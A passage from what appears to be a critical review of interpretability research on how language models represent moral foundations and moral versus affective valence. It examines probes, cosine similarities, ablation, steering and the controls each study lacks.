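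Including sentiment in the non-moral set doesn't solve this problem. Sentiment is only one of the six, so the average of 0.013 measures how little it overlaps with tense or grammar, and doesn't measure its overlap with care or loyalty. A simple first check would be to compare the sentiment direction with each moral direction.

Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges not having run the proposed control, which would contrast pleasant and unpleasant sentences with matched neutral ones. This leaves open whether the shared part is moral or a general response to emotionally charged text. The morally neutral scenes by Cho and colleagues, such as the hot bath and the decomposing rat, would be a useful starting point for that control.

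### Five dimensions and no clusters

The study also reports that the six directions span five "effective dimensions" in every layer, meaning that five principal components are needed to explain at least 90% of the variance among them. Almost any six directions would give the same number, so this result is weak evidence of rich structure.

As with Usman's seven tones, PCA finds at most one fewer component than there are vectors, so six directions give at most five. If every pair of directions has the same cosine similarity, each of the five components explains 20% of the variance. Four components explain only 80%, so the count is five.

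That result doesn't depend on how similar the directions are. Subtracting the average removes the part they share. The parts that remain are smaller when the directions are more similar, but their arrangement is the same. Six directions with cosine similarities of 0.95 would have five effective dimensions, and so would six random ones. Reblitz-Richardson notes that five is the maximum and that random directions reach it, but still treats the number as ruling out a collapse into one direction. The cosine similarities do rule that out, but the dimension count provides no further evidence.

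Reblitz-Richardson also looked for the foundations without using their labels, by clustering the 7-billion-parameter model's hidden states for the moral sentences. The adjusted mutual information between the clusters and the foundations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one, was at most 0.032 in any layer. Probes trained with labels can find the foundations easily, but the sentences evidently differ more in other respects than in which foundation they concern, so an unsupervised method would probably not discover these distinctions.

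The directions also did not form the two groups that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. This is weak evidence against the grouping. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a p-value of 0.10.

### How well the directions carry over to other texts

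If the directions represent the foundations themselves, other texts about the same foundations should give similar directions. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 30 short scenarios from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which psychologists had written and validated independently. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the two directions for the same foundation had cosine similarities of 0.07 for authority, 0.14 for fairness, 0.17 for loyalty, 0.19 for care, 0.20 for sanctity and 0.21 for liberty.

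These similarities are well above the absolute similarity of about 0.016 that is typical of random directions in an evenly spread space with 4,096 coordinates. But they are lower than the similarities between different foundations within one set of texts, which by the same method averaged 0.41 for the sentence pairs in one layer and between 0.42 and 0.62 for the vignettes across layers. So the care directions from the sentence pairs and the vignettes are less alike than the directions for two different foundations typically are within either set. The wording and format of the texts seem to affect these directions more than the foundation does.

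Part of the overlap within each set may come from measuring every foundation against the same neutral baseline, and five vignettes per foundation give a noisy estimate. The reported figures also compare each foundation only with itself. To show foundation-specific content, the care vignettes would have to match the care sentences better than they match the fairness sentences.

Reblitz-Richardson used 20 dilemmas written by Claude for each pair of moral foundations, including one about a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Reblitz-Richardson found a direction for each kind of dilemma and measured how much of its squared length lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its two foundations. Averaged across the kinds of dilemma, using the best layer for each, this share was 11.8%, compared with 4.4% for foundations that the dilemma did not involve. The foundation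 directions therefore contain something specific that carries over to longer texts, but it could be vocabulary, since dilemmas about authority will often mention rules, orders and superiors.

The dilemmas also show that a direction can rank texts well even when its cut-off fails. The directions ranked the moral text above its neutral partner more than 90% of the time, but with cut-offs learned from short sentences, accuracy was only 61.3% in the smaller model and 54.0% in the larger one.

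### Moral violations and breaches of convention

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* compares how 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families represent violations of five moral foundations and breaches of convention, which are odd or impolite but not immoral. This is a better contrast than betraying versus greeting because both sides describe somebody breaking a norm, so the difference between them should contain less general disapproval.

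The study concludes that models separate morality into several dimensions rather than a single dimension of harm, but the separation is modest. The researchers scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation and compared them with a baseline group. In the models without instruction tuning, the two groups differed by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, even in the layer chosen to give the largest difference. In the median model, a random post about authority scored higher than a random baseline post about 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty did so 56% of the time.

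The loyalty and authority foundations were also hard to tell apart, differing by only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations in all 14 models. Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 of those models, whereas in the OLMo models its direction most often grouped with care. Both studies found that loyalty and authority are close, but their results for sanctity differ, so the finer structure may depend on the texts or the models.

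The researchers scored their scenarios with VADER, which rates sentiment mainly from a word list, to check whether the foundation directions might reflect unpleasantness. The average score was −0.19 for authority, −0.07 for care and +0.21 for loyalty, compared with +0.01 for breaches of convention. They conclude that one shared negative direction is unlikely to explain their results.

The VADER averages show that the moral scenarios don't consistently use more negative words. But the loyalty scenarios describe disloyal acts, so their positive average suggests that VADER misses much of what is unpleasant about the events. For example, "He cheerfully told his team's secrets to its rivals" describes a betrayal but contains a positive word. People's ratings of how unpleasant each scenario is would be a better control.

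### Probes for five ethical frameworks

One can train a probe on one kind of moral question and test it on another instead of comparing angles. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan did this in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), using the five parts of ETHICS and six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a separate logistic regression for each part on the last token's hidden state. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on new questions from the same part reached 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism.

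Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other parts, using the layer 65% of the way through each model. The deontology probe, trained on questions about duties, reached an accuracy of 0.67 on virtue. The commonsense probe reached only 0.51 on justice, where guessing would give 0.5. The probes remained very confident when they failed. Xu and colleagues argue that this uneven transfer rules out a single good–bad dimension, which would make transfer uniform.

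The argument assumes that a good–bad score would answer every part of ETHICS equally well. The prompts make this implausible:

| Part of ETHICS | Question in the prompt | Would a good–bad score give the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Is this morally acceptable? | Yes |
| Justice | Is this scenario just? | Mostly |
| Deontology | Should this scenario occur, given an excuse? | Only if it takes the excuse into account |
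| Virtue | Does this behaviour reflect this trait? | Only if the trait is a virtue |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is preferable? | Only by comparing two scores |

For example, kicking a dog reflects the trait "cruel", so the correct answer is yes even though the act is wrong. A perfect good–bad score would give the wrong answer here. Transfer between the five parts would therefore be uneven even if the model had only one moral dimension.

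The utilitarian part's labels record which of two scenarios is more pleasant. Xu and colleagues randomised which one came first, so the probe learned to choose between two positions rather than score a single scenario. A probe that scored single scenarios would have been especially informative, because good transfer to the other parts would suggest that pleasantness helps to answer moral questions.

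A shifted cut-off, as in the earlier example of the news reports, could also produce the failures. If the wording of the justice questions raised every score by enough, the commonsense probe would confidently call every scenario just. With balanced classes, it would then be right half the time, even if it ranked the scenarios perfectly. Xu and colleagues standardised the coordinates using the training data, which would leave such a shift in place. Measuring how often the probe ranks a just scenario above an unjust one would show whether the direction had failed.

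### The checks after submission

Xu and colleagues ran further checks after submitting the paper that weaken their original interpretation. In one, they reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning. The probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions correlated only weakly, so the probes must depend partly on the wording of ETHICS.

Xu and colleagues also steered the models by adding the probe directions to the hidden states. This changed whether a model preferred option A or option B but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. They take this as further evidence that the probes respond more to the structure of the task than to its ethical content. The result is consistent with the probes detecting which letter the model was about to choose.

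The researchers still describe the uneven transfer as a robust finding because it doesn't depend on any causal claim. The transfer figures may well be reproducible, but that isn't enough to support the conclusion about a single dimension. If the probes depend on wording, they could transfer unevenly because the parts of ETHICS are worded differently.

Another result concerns disagreement between the deontology and utilitarian probes. Xu and colleagues calculated a conflict score for each scenario:

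conflict = |p₁ − p₂| × (the smaller of the two confidences)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two probes, and a probe's confidence is 2 × |p − 0.5|. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while 0.9 and 0.5 give 0 because the second probe is undecided. The models' answers varied more from one attempt to the next when conflict was high, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models.

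This might mean that two ethical standards compete inside the model. But harder questions could also cause both the disagreement and the varying answers, and Xu and colleagues did not adjust for difficulty. They also selected scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores, which tends to inflate a correlation. In Llama-3.3-70B, nearly half the scenarios had a conflict score of zero. The researchers suggest that the two standards may partly merge in this model into a simpler distinction between acceptable and unacceptable, which is close to the single dimension they set out to reject.

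### Directions that run from bad to good

A model could represent different kinds of moral content, such as betrayal and theft, in distinct directions and still place both towards the "bad" end of a single verdict direction. To test whether the verdict has a single direction, researchers need to compare the directions that run from bad to good for each kind of content.

Liga and colleagues computed such directions from the better and worse versions of their phrases. Across 14 models, the moral direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94 with the direction for other norms, such as manners and prudence, and 0.62 to 0.88 with the direction for purely descriptive pairs. Both ranges are far above the 0.26 between the six foundations, which suggests that much of the good–bad direction is not specific to morality.

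They also computed a direction for whether a phrase concerns morality or some other standard. Its cosine similarity with the bad-to-good direction was between −0.01 and −0.47, so it pointed partly towards "bad" in nearly every model. The directions for the six foundations, which also separate moral from non-moral text, may contain a similar negative tone, which could also make them overlap without sharing anything specifically moral.

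Reblitz-Richardson provides further evidence of a good–bad direction that works across different situations. Each of 200 additional pairs keeps the same verb and changes one or two mild words to make the act better or worse. The changes affect the motive, the recipient, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him. In another, a man gives his last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger or a wealthy one.

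A probe trained on three of these four types identified the better and worse acts in the fourth with an average accuracy of 84.8%, compared with 59.8% for a classifier based only on which words were present. The probe must therefore use more than a list of good and bad words. In the bread example, "hungry" is presumably a less pleasant word than "wealthy", but it appears in the description of the better act.

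The pleasantness of the whole event could still explain this transfer. Protecting a brother and feeding a hungry person are more pleasant to read about than humiliating a brother and ignoring a hungry person. To separate moral valence from pleasantness, the test set would need pairs in which the better act has the less pleasant outcome. For example, a woman could either lie to spare her brother a deserved punishment or tell the truth and see him punished.

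The high similarities that Liga and colleagues found might also arise because the directions were taken from the last token. At that point the model is about to produce a verdict, and words such as "good" and "bad" can express approval or disapproval by many standards. Directions taken from an earlier token, before the prompt asks for a verdict, might differ more between morality, manners and the quality of objects.

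## Whether models use the directions: ablation and steering

A probe can find moral information in a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that information to reach a verdict. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and the model's preference for "right" over "wrong" depends only on the first. If the second records whether an act is kind, a probe can read it perfectly, but changing it will not affect the verdict. The model may have learned the second coordinate for another purpose, such as predicting how characters in a story will react. Changing the hidden state along a direction can show whether the verdict depends on it.

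### Removing a direction or adding to it

Ablation subtracts the projection of a hidden state x onto a direction d of length one. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

ablation: x − (d · x)d

steering: x + αd

In the first example of a projection, "help a neighbour" lay at (4, 3) and scored 4.8 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). Ablation subtracts 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), which leaves (1.12, −0.84), with a score of 0. Steering the original point with α = −3 gives (2.2, 0.6), which scores 1.8. Ablation gives every text a score of 0, so the model can no longer use the direction to tell texts apart. Steering shifts every score by the same amount, so the texts stay in the same order.

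If ablating a direction changes the model's verdicts, the model was relying on that direction. If it doesn't, the model may still hold the same information along other directions, or later layers may recover it from earlier tokens. Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the verdicts, but strong steering may create hidden states that never occur in normal use.

Ablating a direction by setting its scores to 0 can change hidden states too much when they share a common offset. If the scores range from 8 to 12, for example, this moves every hidden state by at least 8, even though the scores differ from each other by at most 4. Mean ablation instead replaces each score with the average, here 10, which moves no hidden state by more than 2.

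### The double dissociation test

In neuropsychology, a double dissociation occurs when one patient has lost the first of two abilities but kept the second, and another patient has the reverse pattern. The equivalent for a model would look like this:

| Direction removed | Moral judgements | Judgements of pleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Disturbed | Spared |
| Affective | Spared | Disturbed |

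The top row would be weak evidence without the bottom row. The bottom row rules out the possibility that moral questions are just harder, in which case almost any damage would affect them first.

The moral questions should concern unpleasant duties and pleasant wrongs. With an ordinary list of acts, a model whose moral direction has been ablated could still judge most of them correctly by their pleasantness, and the test would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't normally use that direction.

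A large cosine similarity between the two directions causes a further difficulty. Suppose again that a model represents each act as m × a + p × b, where m is its moral value, p its pleasantness, and a and b are directions with a cosine similarity of c. Removing b leaves

m × (a − cb)

The length of a − cb is √(1 − c²), which is 0.6 when c is 0.8. Removing the affective direction therefore shrinks the moral signal by 40%, even though the model represents the two properties separately. Such overlap is realistic, since Liga and colleagues found cosine similarities of up to 0.94 between the bad-to-good directions for moral phrases and for phrases about other norms. At 0.94, only about a third of the signal's length would remain.

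One remedy is to remove only the part of the moral direction that is orthogonal to the affective direction. This leaves every score on the affective direction unchanged, so changes in those scores can't explain any damage to the moral verdicts. But when the two directions overlap heavily, the orthogonal part is short, and errors in estimating the directions make up more of it.

### Comparisons for an intervention

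Steering experiments usually compare a value direction with random directions, using the same α for each. Random directions are much too weak a comparison for ablation. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction accounts for 0.02% of the variance on average. If a value direction accounts for 5%, removing it changes the hidden states far more than removing a random one, whatever the value direction represents. A fairer comparison is a direction that accounts for equal variance but is unrelated to value, such as one for topic or text length.

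An ablation that makes a model answer at random will also change its moral judgements. Researchers should therefore check that the model still works by measuring its perplexity on ordinary text and its accuracy on unrelated questions.

Published interventions often lack some of these checks. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, removing the direction for one moral foundation mainly changed the model's continuations of texts about that foundation. Reblitz-Richardson treats this as preliminary because the experiment had no random directions for comparison, and the largest steering effects came from strengths well outside the normal range. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction, they tested unrelated ratings but not ratings of pleasantness.

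### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Decoded but Unused*, compared the pretrained version of Google's Gemma-3-4B, which was trained only to predict text, with the version trained further to follow instructions. They took 100 fictional dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract account of each. They then asked the model for a moral verdict on each account and measured how much its logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, favoured "Yes" over "No".

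In the instruction-tuned model, the sympathetic account raised the preference for "Yes" by 12.18 logits on average compared with the condemning one. In the pretrained model, the difference was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yet a linear probe distinguished sympathetic from condemning accounts in both models, with 97% accuracy in the tuned model and 92% in the pretrained one. Konrad and colleagues held out all the accounts of a dilemma together, so the probe's accuracy could not come from recognising dilemmas in its training data.

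They then tested whether the framing direction aligned with the judgement direction. The framing direction is the difference in means between the sympathetic and condemning accounts, and the judgement direction is the output embedding of "Yes" minus that of "No". At layer 25 of 34, the cosine similarity between them was 0.31 in the tuned model and 0.04 in the pretrained one. The ratio before rounding is 8.4, but it is less precise than it looks because the pretrained model's figure is close to the 0.016 typical of random directions in this space. The tuned model's figure is clearly above chance.

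Konrad and colleagues tested causation with activation patching in the tuned model. They copied the last token's hidden state from one account into the run on another and measured how much of the difference in verdicts this reproduced. For example, if the sympathetic account scores 0 and the condemning one −12, a condemning state that moves the sympathetic run to −10.6 reproduces 88% of the difference. At layer 20, condemning states inserted into sympathetic runs reproduced 89% of the difference on average, and sympathetic states inserted into condemning runs reproduced 52%. The researchers link this asymmetry to the model's general tendency to condemn. Because patching replaces the whole hidden state, it shows where the framing affects the verdict but not which property of the account is responsible.

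Ablation was more selective. The researchers applied PCA to the differences between paired accounts, removed the first four components and measured how much the framing effect shrank:

| Directions removed | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement direction | 20% | 65% | 81% |
| Four framing directions | 76% | 99% | 94% |
| Four framing directions, at right angles to judgement | 82% | 82% | 52% |
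| Strongest of 20 random sets of four | 23% | 5% | 29% |

The third row weakens the case for using the cosine to measure whether a direction is unused. The directions in that row had no component along the judgement direction, but removing them still eliminated most of the effect in layers 20 and 25. Later layers must therefore use them to produce the verdict. The pretrained model could also use a direction indirectly in this way when the cosine is near zero.

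The researchers also looked for the attention heads that move the answer towards "Yes" in sympathetic accounts. Replacing the outputs of the top ten with their averages reduced the framing effect by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04 logits. Removing ten random heads from the same layers left it at 12.41 on average. But the researchers used the same 100 dilemmas to select the heads and to test them, which Liga and colleagues found makes components look more specific than they are.

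All these interventions were on the tuned model, so the only evidence that the pretrained model doesn't use the framing is that its answers didn't change. But it may not have treated the prompt as a yes-or-no question. Pretrained models can produce moral verdicts in a more natural format. When Liga and colleagues gave them phrases to complete, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally", all seven pretrained models favoured the better version of at least 89% of the moral pairs. It is therefore fair to call the framing "unused" in this yes-or-no task, but not to say the same of moral information in pretrained models generally.

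The change has also been shown in only one pair of models. The researchers measured the framing effect in nine other instruction-tuned models, where it ranged from 3.60 to 17.75 logits, but did not test their pretrained versions. Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest effect, although its peak cosine similarity of 0.25 was not much below Gemma's.

### Does the framing direction contain pleasantness?

Sympathetic and condemning accounts differ in facts and emotions as well as moral attitude, so a change of verdict between them is not necessarily a mistake. In one dilemma, a man destroys most of the world to save his people. He narrates the sympathetic account, which includes the threat of extermination, while a refugee boy who dies in the attack narrates the condemning one.

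In ten dilemmas, Konrad and colleagues kept the length, style and emotional vocabulary the same across the accounts, and the framing effect was still 10.78 logits. Emotional words alone therefore don't explain the effect, although ten dilemmas is a small sample and the events themselves could still differ in pleasantness.

The other control used 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather. At layer 25, the sentiment direction between them had a cosine similarity of 0.02 with the judgement direction, and about zero when the prompt asked whether the actions were justified. Konrad and colleagues conclude that the pathway requires moral content. The result counts against a general link from positive descriptions to "Yes" at that layer. But a description of the weather contains no actions to justify, so the model had little reason to connect pleasantness with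 the answer. It would have been more informative to compare the sentiment direction with the framing direction, and to remove the sentiment direction while the model judged the dilemmas.

The output side of the pathway is less specific. The framing direction also aligned with word pairs such as "true" and "false" or "good" and "bad". Its alignment peaked at an average of 0.16 across nine evaluative pairs, compared with 0.04 for neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". This fits the finding by Liga and colleagues that moral and other evaluations share many of the same mechanisms.

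### Steering along the moral foundations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues built a vector for each of five moral foundations and tested whether adding it changed a model's answers to a moral questionnaire. They had a language model expand each category of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to about 200 one-sentence scenarios. People rated the new violations about as wrong as the originals (3.31 and 3.45 out of 5). Each vector is the difference between the mean last-token activation for violations of that foundation and the mean for breaches of convention.

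Instruction tuning changed the modest separation between the labelled Reddit posts differently across models. At a fixed layer, it increased the separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced the separation for all five moral foundations in Qwen2.5-7B.

Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the foundation vectors contain. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large set. Features are often easier to interpret than the hidden state's own coordinates. For each foundation, they took the ten features most similar to its vector and had a language model describe the texts that activated those features most strongly. Five experts in the theory checked the descriptions.

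Some features match their moral foundation well, such as one for rules that are limited by a higher moral or legal norm. Others seem to respond more to topics or unpleasantness. A care feature for extreme suffering responds strongly to an account of maggots eating rabbits alive, although the quoted passage involves no wrongdoing. An authority feature responds to job titles such as "assistant professor".

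The steering experiments used the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has a five-point scale. The researchers varied the steering strength α from −20% to 20% of the typical length of a hidden state in each layer, and chose the layer where the score for the matching foundation rose most steeply and roughly linearly. The score moved as intended in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the reported slope of 1.42 means that steering at α = 20% raised a score by about 0.28 points. Steering with the sum of the ten sparse features had a larger effect than steering with the foundation vector in 17 of 20 cases.

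Instruction tuning made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B easier to steer, but the Qwen models were two to four times easier to steer before tuning than after. This complicates the idea that instruction tuning connects moral directions to answers. Evidently, moral directions can influence answers in some pretrained models, and the effect of instruction tuning depends on the model family.

Yu and colleagues also measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Steering with the foundation vectors lowered accuracy by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. One of these, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored only 26% before steering, and guessing would give 25%, so the test could hardly have detected any damage to that model.

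The researchers report no steering with random directions. A vector that made the model choose higher numbers for every item could also raise the matching score, but one further experiment makes this less likely as a general explanation. The researchers steered from authority towards care and measured the effect on a questionnaire about personal values, adjusting for a tendency to give high or low ratings throughout. This steering should raise values such as benevolence and lower values such as conformity, and scores moved in the expected direction in 64 of 84 cases. For political ideology, they did so in only 4 of 14 models.

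The study's interventions don't control for affective valence, even though cruelty is usually more unpleasant than bad manners. Yu and colleagues did not remove an affective direction from the foundation vectors or measure whether steering changed judgements of pleasantness. The only direct check is the VADER comparison described earlier.

### How close other studies come to the test

A search for 2026 studies found none that performs the double dissociation between moral and affective valence. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) reports one between two other properties. One direction separates questions that mention a rule from questions that mention consequences, and the other separates acceptable from unacceptable acts. In three models, scores on each direction correlated at 0.86 or more with its own property and at most 0.06 with the other.

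That dissociation is in what the directions encode, not in how the model uses them. Removing either direction had almost no selective effect on the verdicts. Steering along the rule–consequence direction changed the model's acceptability judgments by 1.7 logits on average, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random directions. A direction can therefore influence the verdict even if the two are almost uncorrelated in the data, so low correlations can't replace the causal test. Wording is also a problem, because a classifier based on single words could perfectly separate the two kinds of question.

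Liga and colleagues' results come closer to the top row of the test. Removing the direction associated with moral words slightly weakened moral verdicts in most of the models they tested this way, but hardly affected verdicts on descriptive pairs, which concern things such as the taste of strawberries. They also selected neurons that distinguish moral pairs from pairs about other norms, then tested the models on new pairs with those neurons' activity replaced by its average. In Llama-3.2-1B, the preference for the better version fell by 9% for moral pairs and 1% for pairs about other norms, and rose by 2% for descriptive pairs.

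The neurons may respond to harm more than to morality. Liga and colleagues wrote pairs that keep the danger the same and change only who is at risk, such as driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. People would normally call the first a moral failing and the second imprudent. Removing the neurons weakened the models' verdicts on both versions to a similar degree, and the effect was slightly larger for the moral version in only two models.

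For the bottom row, there is evidence that affective directions influence behaviour, but none that moral judgement survives without them. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) reports that inducing a positive or negative state inside a model changed its choices, even though nothing in the visible text revealed the intervention. The pretrained model already represented valence, but the link to choices developed during training on preferences. Radwan removed a pleasantness direction from Qwen3-8B, which reduced its sentiment accuracy to chance. Testing the same altered model on unpleasant duties and pleasant wrongs would show whether its moral judgement had survived.
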